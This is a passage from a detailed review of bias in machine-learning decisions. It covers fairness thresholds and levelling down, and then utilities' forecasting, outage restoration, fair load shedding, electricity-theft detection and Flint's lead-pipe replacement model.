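Before any adjustment, recall was much higher for some groups than others. In Johnson County, for example, the share of people returning to jail whom the models identified was 40% to 100% higher among White people than among Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues set group thresholds to equalise recall without changing the number of places, then tested them on data from a later period. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision (PPV, the share of selected cases that had the outcome) changed by less than one percentage point in every programme.

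They suggest that the trade-off was negligible partly because the programmes had limited places. Suppose a city can inspect 100 buildings and moves 10 of the inspections from a richer area to a poorer one. If each building it drops has a 62% chance of a serious violation and each one it adds has a 58% chance, the city can expect to find 0.4 fewer serious violations. The loss would be larger if the programme had enough places to reach buildings that were much less likely to have violations, or if the model predicted much less accurately for one group. The four programmes are good evidence that the trade-off can be negligible, but they do not show that it usually is.

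### Making one group worse off

A gap between groups can close because the disadvantaged group gains or because the other group loses. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises "levelling down", which means achieving equality by making every group worse off or by lowering better-off groups to the level of the worst-off. Developers who measure only the gap can do this without noticing.

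The adversarial model described above, for example, was meant to give men and women with high incomes the same chance of being recognised as such. Adding the adversary raised the number of high-income women the model identified from 325 to 327, out of 590 in the test, and lowered the number of high-income men from 2,062 to 1,840, out of 3,256. If a bank had used these predictions to approve loans, two more high-income women and 222 fewer high-income men would have received one. The number of lower-income women wrongly predicted to have high incomes also rose, from 120 to 313.

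Narla found a more extreme case in consumer loans, where one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Using separate thresholds for each income group brought the ratio to 0.97, but only because predicted defaults rose from less than 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the true rate. Part of the rise came from a separate change in how the model balanced its errors, and Narla did not test that change alone.

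*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how eight methods of reducing bias affected each group in 44 prediction tasks. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's rate fell substantially in 31.3% to 62.5%. These results, for tables of data, are more encouraging than those of earlier studies of image and text models, which found losses for advantaged groups without gains for disadvantaged ones.

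Losses for the advantaged group are not always an objection to correcting bias. If a programme has 100 places and some went to group A because of a biased label, correcting the label has to take places from A. Each of those places goes to someone in group B, so this is not levelling down. The objection is stronger when favourable decisions are not scarce. For example, an insurer can investigate fewer honest women without investigating more honest men.

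Chen and colleagues applied the best-performing method only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was similar to applying the method to everyone. The overall rate of favourable decisions rose by only 0.01 on average. However, using different procedures for different groups may be illegal.

### When the population changes

Thresholds and weights depend on the data used to set them. If a lender expands into a new region or retrains its model, the same thresholds may no longer give equal results. Narla proposes a running check that adds up how far each new measurement of the gap exceeds a limit:

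S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + gap_t − 0.11).

The 0.11 is a target of 0.10 plus an allowance of 0.01 for noise. The monitor raises an alert when S passes 0.10. If the gap is 0.14 every month, S grows by 0.03 a month and the alert comes in the fourth month. Someone who checked only once might dismiss a gap of 0.14 as chance.

Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, with an artificial change that undid 60% of each improvement. The monitor caught five models whose gap had been below the target and then grew. It also flagged nine models almost immediately because their gap had never been below the target. A one-time audit could have recorded such a model as a success if its gap had merely shrunk. Because Narla chose the size of the change, the test does not show how often fairness gains disappear in practice.

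Rodolfa and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, since they set thresholds using data from one period and tested them on the next. In Johnson County, recall for Black and White people stayed close to equal across several periods. It varied more for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each group of cases. The gains can therefore last, but an organisation should expect to adjust its thresholds more often for small groups.

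### Using group data lawfully

Group thresholds treat people with the same score differently because of their group, which the law may forbid. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although male drivers had more recorded accidents. In the United States, many lenders cannot legally require applicants to state their race (see the section on hidden bias), so they could not apply group thresholds reliably. In its 2026 opinion, the US Justice Department objected to guidelines that push employers towards race-based decisions, and group thresholds for hiring would be open to the same objection.

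Kamiran and Calders also consider it contradictory to use a characteristic in a decision when the goal is for decisions not to depend on it. Their methods use group data only to prepare the training records, and the finished model does not use a new applicant's group. In their census experiments, results were very similar whether or not the model could use sex when making predictions. This suggests that a developer can comply with a ban on using group data in decisions with little effect on results. A court might still object to weighting training records by race, so pre-processing reduces the legal risk but may not remove it.

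Ruf and Detyniecki point out that an organisation that refuses to collect group data can't compare a model's error rates between groups, because it doesn't know who belongs to them. It can instead keep the data separately for audits and withhold it from the people and software making decisions. Some adjustments don't use protected characteristics. In San Jose, for example, Rodolfa and colleagues equalised results between richer and poorer neighbourhoods, and income is generally not a protected characteristic in US discrimination law.

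### Do human reviewers correct the bias?

Many organisations have a person check a model's recommendations. This helps if the reviewer has information that the model lacks and uses it equally well for every group. Suppose a model flags 100 honest insurance claims from each of two groups, A and B, and a reviewer clears 60 from A and 40 from B. The reviewer has halved the wrong flags but created a gap between the groups that the model did not have.

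The cases described earlier give little reason to rely on human review alone. Doctors at the American hospital did little to correct the racial bias in the scores. Most judges in the bail study made worse predictions than the algorithm when they overruled it, although the study did not compare racial gaps. Staff at the Dutch tax administration made matters worse by adding their own suspicions to the model's inputs.

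At the hospital, doctors got a prompt to consider a patient only if the model's score was high enough, so the process offered no routine way to find sick patients whom the model had ranked lower. An organisation can reduce this problem by having reviewers examine a random sample of the cases that the model did not select.

To find out whether reviewers help, an organisation has to record both the model's recommendation and the final decision, then compare each group's error rates before and after review. If reviewers wrongly clear or confirm flags more often for one group, adjusting the model's thresholds will not fix the problem.

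## Does biased data distort how utilities forecast, maintain and restore supply?

Utilities' operating models usually make predictions about demand and equipment rather than people, but gaps in their data can still harm people. If a neighbourhood's faults are missing from the records, it may wait longer for a new cable or for its power to return.

It is easy to show how skewed records could lead a model to distort a utility's forecasts, maintenance and restoration of supply, and researchers have found unequal outages in several parts of the United States. Evidence that a utility's AI system made supply worse for a particular group is much harder to find.

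### How operating records become skewed

After collecting meter readings, a utility fills in gaps, combines the readings by hour or area, and stores the result. Chen, Napolitano and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing machine learning bias to foster energy justice*, describe how each of these steps can misrepresent some customers. They give examples of what could go wrong but do not measure how often it does.

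Low-income households often lack smart meters, so a model trained only on smart-meter data could underestimate consumption in poorer areas. This problem disappears once every home has a smart meter, but later steps in handling the data can still distort the readings.

Suppose a communication failure during a heatwave erases a district's meter readings between 5 p.m. and 9 p.m. The average home used 1 kWh an hour at both ends of the gap and 3 kWh an hour in the middle. A common way to fill the gap is to draw a straight line between the readings on either side, which gives 1 kWh an hour throughout and misses the peak.

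Averages over time can hide a peak in the same way. A transformer that can safely carry 150 kW might supply 50 kW on average over a month but 170 kW on the hottest evening. If the utility has only monthly bills for the homes on that transformer, a model cannot detect the overload.

Averages over an area hide differences between places. If 90% of a county's customers get their power back in 5 hours and the rest wait 40 hours, the average is 8.5 hours. Chen and colleagues add that utilities report outages for their own service areas, whose boundaries differ from those of counties and census areas. To compare outages with income, an analyst has to split or combine the figures, and the result can depend on the boundaries chosen.

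Fault logs miss any fault that no sensor detects and no resident reports. In the example below, two districts have equally bad equipment, but residents report 80% of the faults in district A and 40% in district B. The utility trains a model on these reports and divides 60 preventive repairs between the districts in proportion to the faults the model predicts. Each repair prevents one fault the following year.

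| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual faults, first year | 100 | 100 |
| Reported faults, first year | 80 | 40 |
| Preventive repairs | 40 | 20 |
| Actual faults, second year | 60 | 80 |
| Reported faults, second year | 48 | 32 |

By the second year, B has a third more faults than A, but A has 50% more recorded faults than B. A model retrained on the new reports would again send most repairs to A. The utility could correct this by estimating each district's reporting rate, for example by comparing residents' calls with faults that meters detected automatically. This comparison would work only if both districts had such meters.

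Repair histories reflect past decisions as well as the condition of the equipment. If a utility replaces old cables early in one district and waits for them to fail in another, the first will have fewer recorded failures. A model trained without the cables' ages and replacement dates may then predict few failures in that district, however old its cables are. Utilities also know most about the equipment they chose to inspect, which creates the selective labels discussed below for theft and water pipes.

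### Unequal outages without AI

A model trained on perfectly accurate records can still reproduce unequal service in its predictions. In *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023) studied eight hurricanes that cut power to more than 15 million customers in the south-eastern United States between 2017 and 2020. For each of 588 counties, they measured the time from the peak of the outage until fewer than 5% of customers lacked power. They compared these times with a federal index of social vulnerability, whose socioeconomic part covers poverty, housing costs, education and health insurance.

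Outages lasted 6.1% longer, or 170 minutes on average, for each tenth of the scale by which a county was more socioeconomically vulnerable. If this relationship holds across the scale, the most vulnerable tenth of counties waited about 70% longer than the least vulnerable tenth. The estimate accounts for wind speed, flood risk, the number of customers affected, population and differences between storms and states. The parts of the index covering race, household composition and housing had no significant relationship with duration. The study is therefore evidence of a gap by income and related disadvantages, but not by race.

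The usual order of repairs may help explain the gap. Utilities first reconnect critical facilities, then businesses, and then as many households as possible in the shortest time. Ganz and colleagues call this order procedurally fair because it ignores who the customers are. But it can disadvantage poorer communities if they are further from business centres or have had less investment in their equipment. This would be a form of disparate impact, although the study did not test the explanation directly. Its measure may also miss some of the longest waits, because it treats an outage as over while up to 5% of a county's customers still have no power.

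Satellite images suggest a different pattern. In *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026) used night-time light to detect outages in census tracts, which are much smaller than counties, after 30 hurricanes between 2012 and 2024. A tract's chance of a detectable outage was 3.47 percentage points higher for every 10 percentile points it ranked higher on the index's scale for minority status and language. Socioeconomic vulnerability was associated with a slightly lower chance of an outage, by 0.84 percentage points. Among tracts that lost power, those with more vulnerable housing and transport recovered more slowly.

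The minority gap remained almost as large when Lim and colleagues compared tracts served by the same utility in the same storm. It fell to 0.70 points when they adjusted for tree cover and paved ground. Built-up areas emit more light, which could make their outages easier to detect. But paved ground also floods more easily, so adjusting for it may remove part of the real disadvantage. Satellites measure light from streets and shops as well as homes, so they are a useful check on utilities' records but cannot replace them.

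The two studies measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. A poor district may be slightly less likely to lose power but wait longer to get it back.

During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, the Texas grid could not meet the demand for heating, so operators ordered rolling blackouts. These are meant to move from area to area so that everyone shares the burden. At one point nearly 4.3 million customers had no power, and some areas went without it for more than three days in a row. The burden was uneven, but these figures alone do not show whether it fell more heavily on poor or minority neighbourhoods. Utilities seldom publish outage records for small areas, so researchers have used substitutes such as mobile-phone activity.

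The pattern may be reversed in North Carolina. In a Duke University master's project, *Power Outages and Social Vulnerability*, Kagiliery (2026) combined outage records with census and environmental data and found that racial identity and income were significant indicators of *shorter* outages. Kagiliery notes the data's resolution as a limitation and calls for further research.

Kagiliery's result is still a reason not to assume that every utility has the same disparity. A utility that adjusted its model to correct a disparity found elsewhere might create a new one. The result concerns average outage duration in one state, while Ganz and colleagues studied recovery from major hurricanes across nine states. They also found that densely populated counties regained power sooner. If many of North Carolina's minority residents live in cities, that could explain Kagiliery's result without any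 favourable treatment.

### Forecasting demand

A utility plans supply using the total demand of thousands of homes, so many errors in the forecasts for individual homes cancel out. If forecasts for 10,000 homes are typically off by 0.5 kWh in random directions, the total will typically be off by about 50 kWh (0.5 × √10,000). If every forecast is 0.5 kWh too low, the total will be 5,000 kWh too low. A consistent underestimate for one district therefore threatens its supply more than large random errors do. Accuracy for individual homes matters more when a utility makes decisions about each home, such as which households to invite to cut consumption at peak times.

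*An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues, August 2026) compared nine kinds of neural network on this task, using hourly readings from 560 London homes. The data came with ACORN categories, a classification based on characteristics such as income, education and age. The table gives each category's mean squared error when the models used four days of readings to forecast the next week.

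| ACORN category | Share of homes | Error of the best model | Error of the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 39.4% | 0.221 | 0.233 |
| Comfortable | 27.4% | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Adversity | 31.9% | 0.104 | 0.108 |
| Challenged | 1.3% | 0.134 | 0.192 |

The error for affluent homes was about twice the error for homes in the "Adversity" category, whichever model the researchers used. But affluent homes use more electricity, so the same percentage error produces a larger error in kWh. A larger error in kWh can even be a smaller percentage error. For example, an error of 0.5 kWh is 50% of an hourly consumption of 1 kWh, while an error of 0.3 kWh is 60% of an hourly consumption of 0.5 kWh. Squared errors alone are therefore not enough to determine which group got less useful forecasts.

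The choice of model made a noticeable difference only for the "Challenged" category, where transformer models did best. But the sample had only seven such homes, and the gap between the best and worst models (0.058) was smaller than the standard error of any model's average (0.069 to 0.110). Kavoosighafi and colleagues conclude that the ranking is not stable. Comparing the models' errors home by home would be a sharper test, because all nine models forecast the same seven homes, but the result would still depend heavily on one or two unusual households.

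The researchers used only about a tenth of the 5,561 homes in the full dataset, to save computing time. If 1.3% of the full dataset is in the "Challenged" category, it contains about 70 such homes. Using all of them would have cut the standard errors by roughly two thirds.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 73 American homes, grouped by type of building. No model had a clear advantage for apartments, the smallest group. Town homes had errors of about 1.3, compared with 0.5 for detached houses and 0.3 for apartments. The researchers attribute the differences to how much electricity each type of home uses, but detached houses had higher peak consumption than town homes and still had lower errors. The data included only about 15 town homes, so a few households with erratic consumption could explain the high errors for that group.

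In the London data, the nine models were nearly equivalent in practice, so a utility is unlikely to close a gap between large groups just by buying a more complex model. The benchmark provides no robust evidence that any model is better for small groups. It also did not cover any decisions based on the forecasts, so it does not show whether anyone received worse service.

### Concept drift

A forecast can also become biased because conditions change after training. *AI Bias in Power Systems Domain* (2025), a study from RWTH Aachen University and the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied Information Technology, describes this as concept drift. Let W be the information available to a forecaster, such as past load and weather, and X the load that follows. Drift occurs at time t if

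P_t(W, X) ≠ P_(t+1)(W, X).

Each side can be split into two parts:

P(W, X) = P(W) × P(X | W).

If summers get hotter but people respond to a hot day as before, P(W) changes but P(X | W) does not, which is called covariate shift. If more homes install air conditioning, the same hot day leads to higher demand, so P(X | W) changes. Chen and colleagues give the example of the pandemic, when many people began working from home. A model that still assumed they used electricity at the office would underestimate daytime demand in residential areas, and a utility could then plan its rolling blackouts badly.

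Drift can be sudden or slow, and some of it recurs, as with weekends and seasons. Forecasters handle recurring drift by including the day or season as a feature. For other drift, a utility can track the model's errors or compare incoming data with the training data, and retrain the model when the errors grow or the data diverge. If there is too little new data to train from scratch, it can adjust the existing model instead. The Aachen study cites work by Azeem and colleagues in which a method of this kind improved accuracy by 7% to 15%.

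Monitoring only the overall error can miss drift in a small group. Suppose 5% of homes switch to electric heating and the average error for those homes doubles. The overall average rises by only 5%, so an alarm set at a 10% rise would not go off. If those homes were all in the same district, checking errors by district would reveal the problem.

In the Aachen study's most striking result, a model trained on German load data had a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.0263 on other German data and 71.7954 on Italian data. The researchers call this a 273,000% loss of accuracy.

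The figures are hard to explain unless the two errors are on different scales. If both are in gigawatts, the German error is 26 megawatts in a country that uses tens of thousands, and the Italian error exceeds Italy's record demand of about 60 gigawatts. If the researchers scaled the German loads to run from 0 to 1 and scaled the Italian loads the same way, the forecasts for Italy missed by about 70 times the entire German range. Mismatched scales would easily produce a large error, because a forecast of 0.5 on one scale differs by 39.5 from a load of 40 on another, even if both represent the same demand. A scaling error is likely but unconfirmed, because the paper does not give units.

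Whatever its cause, the jump measures how badly a model transferred from one country to another. The study calls this "sudden drift", although nothing changed over time. No utility would normally forecast Italian demand with a model trained only on German data, so the test is weak evidence about how much drift harms forecasts in practice. It also did not compare social groups, so it provides no evidence about who would be harmed.

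### Predicting failures and outages

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to find equipment that is likely to fail, so that a utility can repair it first. Serious faults are rare, and engineers can't break working equipment to collect examples, so they often train models on simulated faults, which may not resemble real ones. Some grid sensors take readings every few milliseconds or faster, but operators commonly reduce these to one stored value every 15 minutes to an hour, which can erase the brief disturbance that came before a fault.

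In the Aachen study's maintenance case, the researchers trained four types of neural network to forecast a solar power plant's performance over the next seven days, and checked whether the forecasts correctly predicted when performance would fall below a fault threshold. No network performed consistently well on all three of their measures, which illustrates how difficult the task is with limited and changing data. Data from a single plant cannot show whether a utility maintains equipment better in some communities than in others.

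One remedy the study proposes is to average several models that use different lengths of past data. If K models each have an expected squared error of v, and c is the average product of two models' errors, the expected squared error of their average is

v/K + (K − 1)c/K.

With five models and v = 1, averaging reduces the error to 0.2 if the models' mistakes are unrelated (c = 0) but leaves it at 1 if all five make the same mistakes (c = 1). Averaging would therefore help with random errors but not with faults missing from all the models' training data. Five models trained on the reports from districts A and B would all underestimate the faults in B.

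Outage prediction applies the same idea to whole areas. *Predictive Modeling of Power Outages during Extreme Events* (Fatehi, Biswas and Nazari, 2025) used data on weather, past outages, infrastructure and socioeconomic conditions to predict how many customers would lose power in 20 Michigan counties. In one of its models, precipitation accounted for 19% of total feature importance, wind speed for 13.5% and average income for 1.4%.

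The low figure for income does not mean that rich and poor counties received equal service, because the model had only one income estimate per county, which could not help it predict changes from hour to hour. Data on past outages and infrastructure may also have carried some of the same information as income. Fatehi and colleagues tested their models on a single flood in Wayne County and did not compare errors between social groups, so we cannot tell from their study whether service in Michigan was unequal or whether the models would make it so.

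Two details of the data could put some places at a disadvantage. The outage records count customer accounts, so a block of flats with one shared account counts as one customer, however many people live there. The researchers also created extra training examples of large outages and discarded half of the small ones, using 380 customers as the threshold. An outage affecting 300 of a county's 3,000 customers would therefore be "small", while one affecting 400 of 800,000 would be "large". A threshold based on the share of customers would avoid this, though it would give less weight to the total number of people without power.

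### Sharing out power cuts

When a damaged grid cannot meet demand, operators disconnect some customers to prevent a wider collapse, a practice called load shedding. The simplest plan minimises the total demand disconnected, but most of the cuts may be in the same few places because of where the damaged lines are.

Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, add a limit on how unequal the cuts can be. If x_i is the power cut from customer i and there are n customers, the plan minimises

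Σ x_i, subject to (1 − ε + ε√n) × √(Σ x_i²) ≤ Σ x_i,

as well as the physical limits of the grid. Setting ε = 0 permits any division, and ε = 1 requires equal cuts. If two customers have to give up 10 MW in total, ε = 0.9 allows a split of about 6.2 MW and 3.8 MW, but nothing more unequal.

The researchers tested this on a small simulated grid with 11 customers, in 9,765 scenarios that each had five damaged lines. Where the grid could achieve the fairness level ε = 0.9, requiring it reduced efficiency by at most about 4%, so a plan that would otherwise cut 96 MW would cut no more than about 100 MW. The grid could not achieve that level in 1,715 scenarios, and full equality was impossible in 9,131.

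Equal cuts in megawatts may not be fair either. A cut of 10 MW takes 10% of the supply of an area that needs 100 MW and half the supply of one that needs 20 MW. Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, compare percentages instead. If g_i is the power generated at location i, C_i its cost, D_i the demand there and s_i the share of that demand the operator cuts, their plan minimises

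Σ C_i(g_i) + λ Σ s_i D_i.

The weight λ is large, so avoiding cuts takes priority over saving on generation. The plan also limits how far any location's percentage can exceed the average and how much two locations can differ. A further limit protects vulnerable areas:

Σ s_i v_i ≤ ε,

where v_i is a score from 0 to 1 for a characteristic such as disability or minority status, and ε here is the maximum allowed total. Suppose two areas with equal demand score 0.8 and 0.2, and the operator has to cut a total equal to 20% of one area's demand. Cutting 10% from each gives a sum of 0.10. With a limit of 0.06, the operator can cut at most about 3% from the more vulnerable area and has to cut 17% from the other. Zhou and colleagues describe the purpose as making cuts independent of these characteristics, but in this example the rule gives the vulnerable area preferential treatment. That may be justified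 if a power cut is more dangerous there.

In this system, machine learning predicts which limits will affect the answer, so that the computer can ignore the rest. It does not decide what is fair. On a simulated grid with 73 locations, this reduced the median calculation time from 6.1 seconds to 0.0003 seconds. The study does not report how much extra power would have to be cut to meet the fairness limits, and neither study tested its plan on a working grid.

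Fairness can enter restoration through weights. If n_i customers in area i wait T_i hours for power, a utility can choose the order of repairs that minimises

Σ w_i n_i T_i,

where w_i is higher for areas in which an outage does more harm. Suppose one crew needs two hours in each of two areas, with 1,000 customers in the first and 900 in the second. With equal weights, the crew starts in the first. A weight of 1.5 for the second area makes it go there first, which adds 200 customer-hours to a total of 5,600, or about 4%. If the second area had only 200 customers, it would need a weight above 5 to go first, and the change would add 57%.

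These weights multiply the number of customers that the utility knows are without power. If 400 of the 900 customers in the second area have no smart meter and have not called, the utility counts 500 there. Even with the weight of 1.5, it would still send the crew to the first area.

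## What happens when a utility learns only from places it has inspected?

A utility can learn some things only by sending someone to look, such as whether a customer has bypassed a meter or what metal a buried water pipe is made of. A model trained on the results therefore learns only from the places the utility chose to inspect. This is called the selective labels problem, and it has affected both the search for electricity theft and the replacement of lead water pipes in Flint, Michigan. Customers flagged by a theft model come under suspicion, while households flagged in Flint could get a new pipe sooner.

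### Where inspectors have looked for theft

Non-technical losses are electricity that a utility delivers but does not properly bill, mainly because of theft, faulty meters or errors. In countries such as Brazil and India they can reach 40% of the electricity distributed. To decide which customers to inspect, utilities train models on the results of earlier inspections.

Those inspections rarely cover customers evenly. In *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*, Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues (2017) give the example of a small inland city where the weather changes more during the year than in a large coastal city. Consumption there also changes more, which triggers inspections, so most of the training data comes from the small city. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection*, Coma-Puig and Carmona (2020) describe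 a model they built for a Spanish utility. The utility's records contained too many customers who had been caught before and too few from regions where the company saw no business reason to inspect.

Glauner and colleagues measured how much inspected customers differed from uninspected ones at a Brazilian utility with 3.6 million customers and 820,000 inspection results. Inspectors had visited about 620,000 customers at least once and about 3 million never. The researchers trained decision trees to tell the two groups apart, using one feature at a time. If inspectors had chosen customers at random, the trees would have done no better than guessing. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trees scored 0.22 using location, 0.16 using customer class (such as residential or industrial) and 0.04 using contract status. With all six features together, they scored 0.27. Inspectors had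 therefore favoured certain places and customer types, though not overwhelmingly. The study did not measure how many wrong predictions this bias caused.

Some models use a neighbourhood's inspection history as a feature. Glauner, State and colleagues (2016), in *Neighborhood Features Help Detecting Non-Technical Losses in Big Data Sets*, divided a map into cells and calculated the share of customers inspected in each cell and the share of those inspections that found a loss. These features help because theft clusters geographically. But a cell with a single inspection has a loss rate of either 0% or 100%. And if inspectors visited only suspicious homes, the loss rate overstates theft among everyone else.

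Coma-Puig and Carmona's model counted past cases in a customer's zone, street and building. These counts grow with the number of inspections. If 10% of homes in each of two large buildings steal electricity, and inspectors check 50 random homes in the first and 10 in the second, they will find about five cases in the first and one in the second. An honest resident of the first building can then get a higher score because inspectors checked more homes there. The results of each round also became new training data, creating a feedback loop.

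The Spanish model also used regional income, on the assumption that people in poorer regions may commit more fraud. Coma-Puig and Carmona do not test this assumption. If the model rates customers in poorer regions as more likely to commit fraud, two customers with identical consumption can face different chances of inspection because of how much their neighbours earn.

### Reweighting the inspections

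*The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey, criticises earlier research for assuming that inspected customers represent all customers. Glauner, State and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets*, tried to correct this for 150,700 customers of a Brazilian utility. They gave each training record the weight

w = P_test(x) / P_train(x),

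where x is a feature such as location, "train" refers to the inspected customers and "test" to the population where the utility will use the model. Suppose 10% of customers live in rural areas but 40% of inspections took place there. Each rural record gets a weight of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, and every other record gets 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. Unlike reweighing for fairness, this aims to match the mix of customers, not to equalise outcomes between groups.

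The researchers corrected for location, customer class and class imbalance, meaning a difference between the training data and the population in the share of customers with a loss. They combined the n weights for each record with a harmonic mean:

w = n / (1/w₁ + 1/w₂ + … + 1/w_n).

Using the harmonic mean prevents one very large weight from dominating. The harmonic mean of 0.5 and 20 is about 0.98, while the ordinary average is 10.25. But the correction is incomplete. If location and customer class are unrelated, a record with a weight of 2 for each should have a combined weight of 4, but the harmonic mean gives it a weight of 2.

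| Biases corrected | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.595 |
| Class imbalance | 0.644 |
| Class imbalance and location | 0.714 |
| Class imbalance, location and customer class | 0.740 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from correcting for location and customer class. But the researchers repeatedly trained the model on nine tenths of the inspected customers and tested it on the rest, so the results do not show how well it would work on customers nobody had inspected. The gains are also hard to explain, because giving rarely inspected customers more weight in training would normally lower a model's score on a test dominated by frequently inspected ones. The researchers do not say whether they weighted the test results as well. They planned to choose an unbiased test set by hand in future work.

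Weighting also needs information that the utility may lack. If nobody has inspected a district, P_train(x) is zero there and the weight is undefined. Correcting for class imbalance requires the share of all customers who cause losses, which the utility cannot estimate from its inspections alone. Weights also cannot correct for tips that inspectors acted on but never recorded. In Spain, Coma-Puig and Carmona tried giving more weight to under-represented customers, but the results were inconclusive.

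### What false accusations cost

Most customers are honest, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations. *EnThM* (2026), which proposes a detection method for smart meters, reports a rate of 0.25%. At that rate, a utility with a million customers, 1% of whom steal, would flag 2,475 honest customers. If the model also caught 80% of the thieves, nearly a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

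This rate is an overall figure, so it could be much higher in some districts. Recent studies tend to emphasize a single figure for all customers, and evidence about errors by area or income is hard to find.

*A Hybrid Stacking Ensemble Model with Multidimensional Features for Electricity Theft Detection* (Haramaini, Fitri and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspectors using its model in West Java, Indonesia, found theft at 72.0% of the 12,407 customers they visited, compared with 15.3% under the utility's old rules. About 3,500 visits found no theft, compared with about 10,500 for the same number of visits at the old rate, so a better model can spare many honest people an inspection. But the model's features include an area's economic output and a "location vulnerability index", and the overall hit rate does not show whether the remaining mistaken visits fell mainly on poorer areas.

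The study's labels mark about 4% of 2.36 million customers as thieves, far below the share that inspectors found under the old rules. This suggests that the researchers counted many uninspected customers as honest. Monteiro, Castor and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Electricity Fraud Detection*, acknowledge that the non-fraud class in such data "inevitably contains undetected fraud cases". Their AUC of 0.999 at a Peruvian utility may therefore partly measure how well the model agrees with past detection. Inspection results can also be wrong, because thieves sometimes threaten or bribe technicians, and a successful bribe puts a thief in the training data as an honest customer.

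The harm to an honest customer depends on how the utility responds to a flag. A meter check takes some of the customer's time and may embarrass them. If the utility charges for electricity it assumes the customer stole, or cuts off the supply before checking, the customer may have to prove that an unusually low bill was genuine. A household that cuts back because it cannot afford electricity can show the same fall in recorded consumption as one that has tampered with its meter.

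Some evidence of theft does not depend on past inspections. E.DSO's *AI-Powered Fraud Detection* (2025), a case study from an association of European grid operators, describes how the Spanish distributor UFD combines sensors on its power lines with data from over 3 million smart meters. If a line delivers 1,000 kWh, the meters on it record 850 kWh and the wires lose 50 kWh, then 100 kWh are missing, regardless of who lives there. This comparison does not identify the home responsible, and it requires an accurate map of the network, which Glauner and colleagues consider impractical in countries where connections change rapidly.

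### Flint's lead pipes

In April 2014, Flint switched its water supply to the local river to save money. Officials did not treat the water properly, so it corroded the pipes and exposed residents to lead. The city then needed to replace hazardous service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main, but did not know where they were. Its records were old maps and more than 100,000 handwritten index cards.

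In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) compared the records with what crews and inspectors found. Of 1,489 homes that the records listed as copper, 355 (24%) had lead in the public part of the line, between the main and the edge of the property. Conversely, 24 of the 84 homes listed as "lead" had copper throughout. The records gave no material for another 2,034 homes, and only 152 of these had copper throughout.

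In the first large round of digging, crews found lead at 165 of 171 homes (96%), although the records had indicated 40%. But officials had chosen homes with high lead levels in the water, or with residents such as pregnant women and young children, and most of the homes were in three neighbourhoods. Combining the records with the early digs, the researchers estimated that the city needed between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements.

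To get a more representative sample, the researchers persuaded officials to use hydrovacs, trucks that loosen soil with a jet of water and suck it up to expose a small section of pipe. They chose some homes for inspection to represent the city and others because they were of particular interest. By September 2017 the city had replaced hazardous lines at 4,419 of the 6,506 homes whose pipes it had identified, or 68%. Wider digging brought the share down further. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020), crews had found lead or galvanised steel at 9,736 of 26,106 homes, or 37%.

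If that rate held for all of Flint's 55,893 properties, about 20,800 would have hazardous pipes, near the bottom of the researchers' range. The true total is uncertain because the programme covered only homes with active water accounts, and about a third of the city's homes stood empty. *Legal Battle to Remove Flint’s Lead Pipes is Officially Closed*, by NRDC, an environmental group that sued the city, puts the final number of replacements lower, at nearly 11,000. The early sample was a poor guide to the city, and much of the correction came from digging almost everywhere.

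### Exploring and replacing

ActiveRemediation, the researchers' system, estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous pipe from city records, water tests and features such as the home's age, value and location. It then adjusted the estimates by voting precinct, moving those for precincts with few inspections closer to the city average. Cheaper homes were more likely to have lead, so using property value could direct help to poorer households. Using regional income in the Spanish theft model could instead make the utility more likely to suspect them.

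In each round, the system selected homes for hydrovac inspection, updated its estimates with the results, and then recommended replacing the pipes most likely to be hazardous. It chose homes for inspection at random but gave more weight to uncertain cases, many with an estimated risk near 70%. A home with a 99% risk is a good candidate for replacement, but inspecting it does little to improve the model's estimates.

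Inspections could also save money directly. A hydrovac visit cost as little as $250, and digging up a safe pipe cost $2,500. If p is the chance that the pipe is hazardous, inspecting first is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × $2,500 > $250,

or when p is below 90%. Hydrovacs failed at 20% to 25% of homes because they could not dig through pavement, which lowers the break-even point to about 87%.

In a simulation using homes whose pipe materials were already known, the system cut unnecessary replacement visits from 18.8% to 2.0% and the cost of each successful replacement from $5,818 to $5,196. Officials had picked many of those homes because they expected to find lead, so the result may not apply to the whole city. A simulation of the other homes gave similar savings, but it relied on pipe materials predicted from the same data.

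### Did the model raise the hit rate from 15% to 80%?

BlueConduit, which now sells the developers' predictions, says that crews found hazardous pipes in about 80% of digs when Flint used the model in 2016 and 2017, and in 15% after an outside firm, AECOM, took over in 2018. Bridge Magazine reported that, according to the city's court filings, AECOM did not appear to be using the model. In March 2019 the city agreed to use it again, and the model put about 4,000 homes at the top of the list.

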